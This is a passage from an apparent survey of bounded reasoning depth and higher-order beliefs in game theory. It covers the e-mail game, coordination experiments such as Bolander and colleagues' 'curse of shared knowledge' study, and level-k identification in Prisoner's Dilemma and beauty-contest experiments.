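Limited depth of reasoning can also remove equilibria. Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, in *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*, adapt Kets's approach to agents who plan together over several steps. In one example, a robot and a person collect food. Loading a heavy item together is worth 1.5 to each, while the person can load another item alone for 1. A person who dislikes robots gets only 1 from the joint task, so the robot's plan depends on whether the person dislikes robots.

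An agent of finite depth can evaluate the other player's plan only if the plan prescribes the same behavior for all the types that the agent cannot distinguish. Suppose Ann cannot distinguish two types of Bob who differ only in what they think she believes about his patience. If Bob's plan has one of them cooperate and the other defect, she cannot calculate her expected payoff from cooperating.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require every agent's plan to be comprehensible to the others in this sense. In a one-step game, any equilibrium that meets this requirement is also a Bayesian equilibrium. The reverse is not true, because some Bayesian equilibria rely on beliefs of infinite level and so are unavailable to finite agents. Sometimes no equilibrium meets the requirement, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues accept because some equilibria are too complicated for agents with finite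 abilities. The requirement also makes the search for an equilibrium faster, since there are fewer plans to consider.

### The e-mail game in the laboratory

Colin Camerer reported an experiment on a version of the e-mail game in his book *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003). The subjects played repeatedly with changing partners, and the number of messages was capped. According to Strzalecki, the share who attacked rose with the number of messages in every repetition. Early on, very few held back, and nobody did after six or more messages. One would expect this if players at every level of reasoning attack after some finite number of messages.

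Later, the subjects required more and more messages before they would attack, until the number exceeded the maximum and the attacks stopped. Strzalecki offers two explanations. The subjects may have learned that others reason further than they had thought, or they may have had time to think the game through and reason further themselves. He concludes that limited depth of reasoning matters most in games that are new to the players, and that standard equilibrium theory may describe familiar games better.

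When the number of messages is capped, even players who can reason without limit can attack together once every message has arrived, so the subjects passed up attacks that perfect reasoning would have allowed. Spreading doubt may have influenced their choices, but those choices do not show that they had worked out Rubinstein's argument.

In *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission*, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) tested several versions of the e-mail game. Binmore and Samuelson's model predicts that players will take more notice of messages if they choose whether to send them, or if communication is costly. The experiment produced little evidence for this, and some results contradicted it.

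Camerer's pattern does not extend to all games of this type. Strzalecki notes that people behaved differently in two experiments on similar coordination games, one by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) and one by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007). Heifetz and Kets cite both among studies of how depth of reasoning affects what people do when they coordinate with noisy information.

### Mistaking a few steps for common knowledge

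Newer experiments look more directly at what people do when a fact is known to several orders but is not common knowledge. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, ran three experiments with 802 participants. In their two-person game, the players can safely choose the option with the highest payoff only if a certain fact is common knowledge, which it never is. Depending on the situation, both players know the fact, or both know that both know it, and so on up to some finite order. The players exchange no messages, because the different orders are built into the game from the start.

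The participants behaved as though they had common knowledge even when they shared only a few orders of knowledge, and they reported similar levels of certainty in both cases. In follow-up questions and interviews, they said coordination was guaranteed when it was not. They paid significant penalties when coordination failed, and would have earned more by recognizing the difference and playing safe.

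Bolander and colleagues suggest this may happen because players can't tell a few orders of knowledge from common knowledge, or because they can tell but assume that the other player can't. In the second case, a player resembles one of Strzalecki's sophisticated generals, who attacks because he expects simpler ones to attack.

Earlier experiments had found that people act differently under common knowledge. In those experiments, the researchers made it clear to participants whether a fact was common knowledge, for example by announcing it publicly to one group and sending private messages to another. Bolander and colleagues' participants had to work this out for themselves, which is closer to the generals' situation.

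Players sometimes coordinate well without common knowledge. In a laboratory coordination game by Külpmann and Khantadze (2016), around 76% of subjects chose the strategy from the best equilibrium even though they lacked common knowledge. Another 9% failed to coordinate because of their beliefs about the facts, and a further 9% because of their higher-order beliefs.

*The importance of higher-order beliefs to successful coordination* found that good news about another person's beliefs affects behavior more than bad news does. In its experiment, a modified stag hunt, players decide whether to invest in a joint project. They were especially willing to invest when they believed that others were optimistic about them. But players who learned that others thought them unlikely to invest behaved no differently from players who had no information about what others thought. By contrast, a patient Ann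 in the second table of patient and impatient types has to defect because she knows that Bob's confidence is only 0.3. People who know nothing about the other's beliefs may already be pessimistic, which would explain why good news made players in the experiment more willing to invest while bad news changed little.

Equilibrium can predict behavior poorly when several people have to anticipate one another. In *Higher-order Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Calford and Chakraborty (2021) designed a game in which four players move in turn and their moves reveal what they believe about the others. The game has only one equilibrium in which each player would choose optimally at every point. Subjects reached it less than 5% of the time.

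### What a choice reveals

Bolander and colleagues had to ask participants what they were thinking, because the two explanations under consideration predict the same choices. Experiments on depth of reasoning often face this problem. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), written for tests of language models, states that, in general, an action reveals a player's level only if different levels choose different actions. It gives the example of a negotiation game in which levels 0 and 2 make the same proposal.

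In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it is particularly hard to infer players' levels of reasoning from their strategies. If players choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, then in one version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment grim trigger is a best response when the other player follows it with probability at least 0.16. If level 0 picks a strategy at random, a level-1 player expects the other to follow grim trigger with probability one half, so she follows it. A level-2 player is certain that the other will follow grim trigger, so she does too. In the version where the required probability is 0.81, levels 1 and 2 both always defect. An observer who sees only the strategies therefore cannot tell these two levels apart in either version.

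Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, used data on both strategies and beliefs. In 27 sessions at Purdue University, 394 students each played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners. The payoffs came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, and after each round the game continued with probability 3/4. Before each game, students chose one of ten strategies, including grim trigger, tit-for-tat and always defecting. In the first and last games, they also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate reports.

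In Gill and Rosokha's model, level 0 chooses each of the ten strategies with equal probability. A level-1 player should report nearly equal probabilities and choose a strategy close to the best reply. A level-2 player should expect others to choose what level 1 chooses, and reply to that. How much error to allow is a matter of judgment. Hardly anyone fits if the test allows little error, and many students fit both levels if it allows a lot. Gill and Rosokha chose the allowance that assigned the largest share of students to exactly one level.

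Many of the students fitted level 1 or level 2. Among those who defected, one did so because she thought others were choosing at random, and another because she expected them to defect. Students who did better on a test of logical reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1, but higher scores did not predict more cooperation. Level 2 was also more common in the last game than in the first.

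Asking players about their beliefs also shows how uncertain the bottom level is. In the "beauty contest", everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If unthinking players average 50, level 1 players name 33 and level 2 players name 22. But a player who names 33 could also be at level 2 and expect unthinking players to average 75.

To separate such cases, experimenters can put players in teams and read the messages in which teammates explain their suggestions to each other. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports a repeat of such an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski. The average belief about what unthinking players would choose was similar in both, but only 13 of the 35 beliefs in the new experiment were exactly 50, compared with 21 of 36 in the earlier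 one. The new beliefs also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 21 instead of 12. The average suggested number was 37, compared with 44 before. Because starting points vary this much, the number a player names is not enough to determine how many steps the player reasoned.
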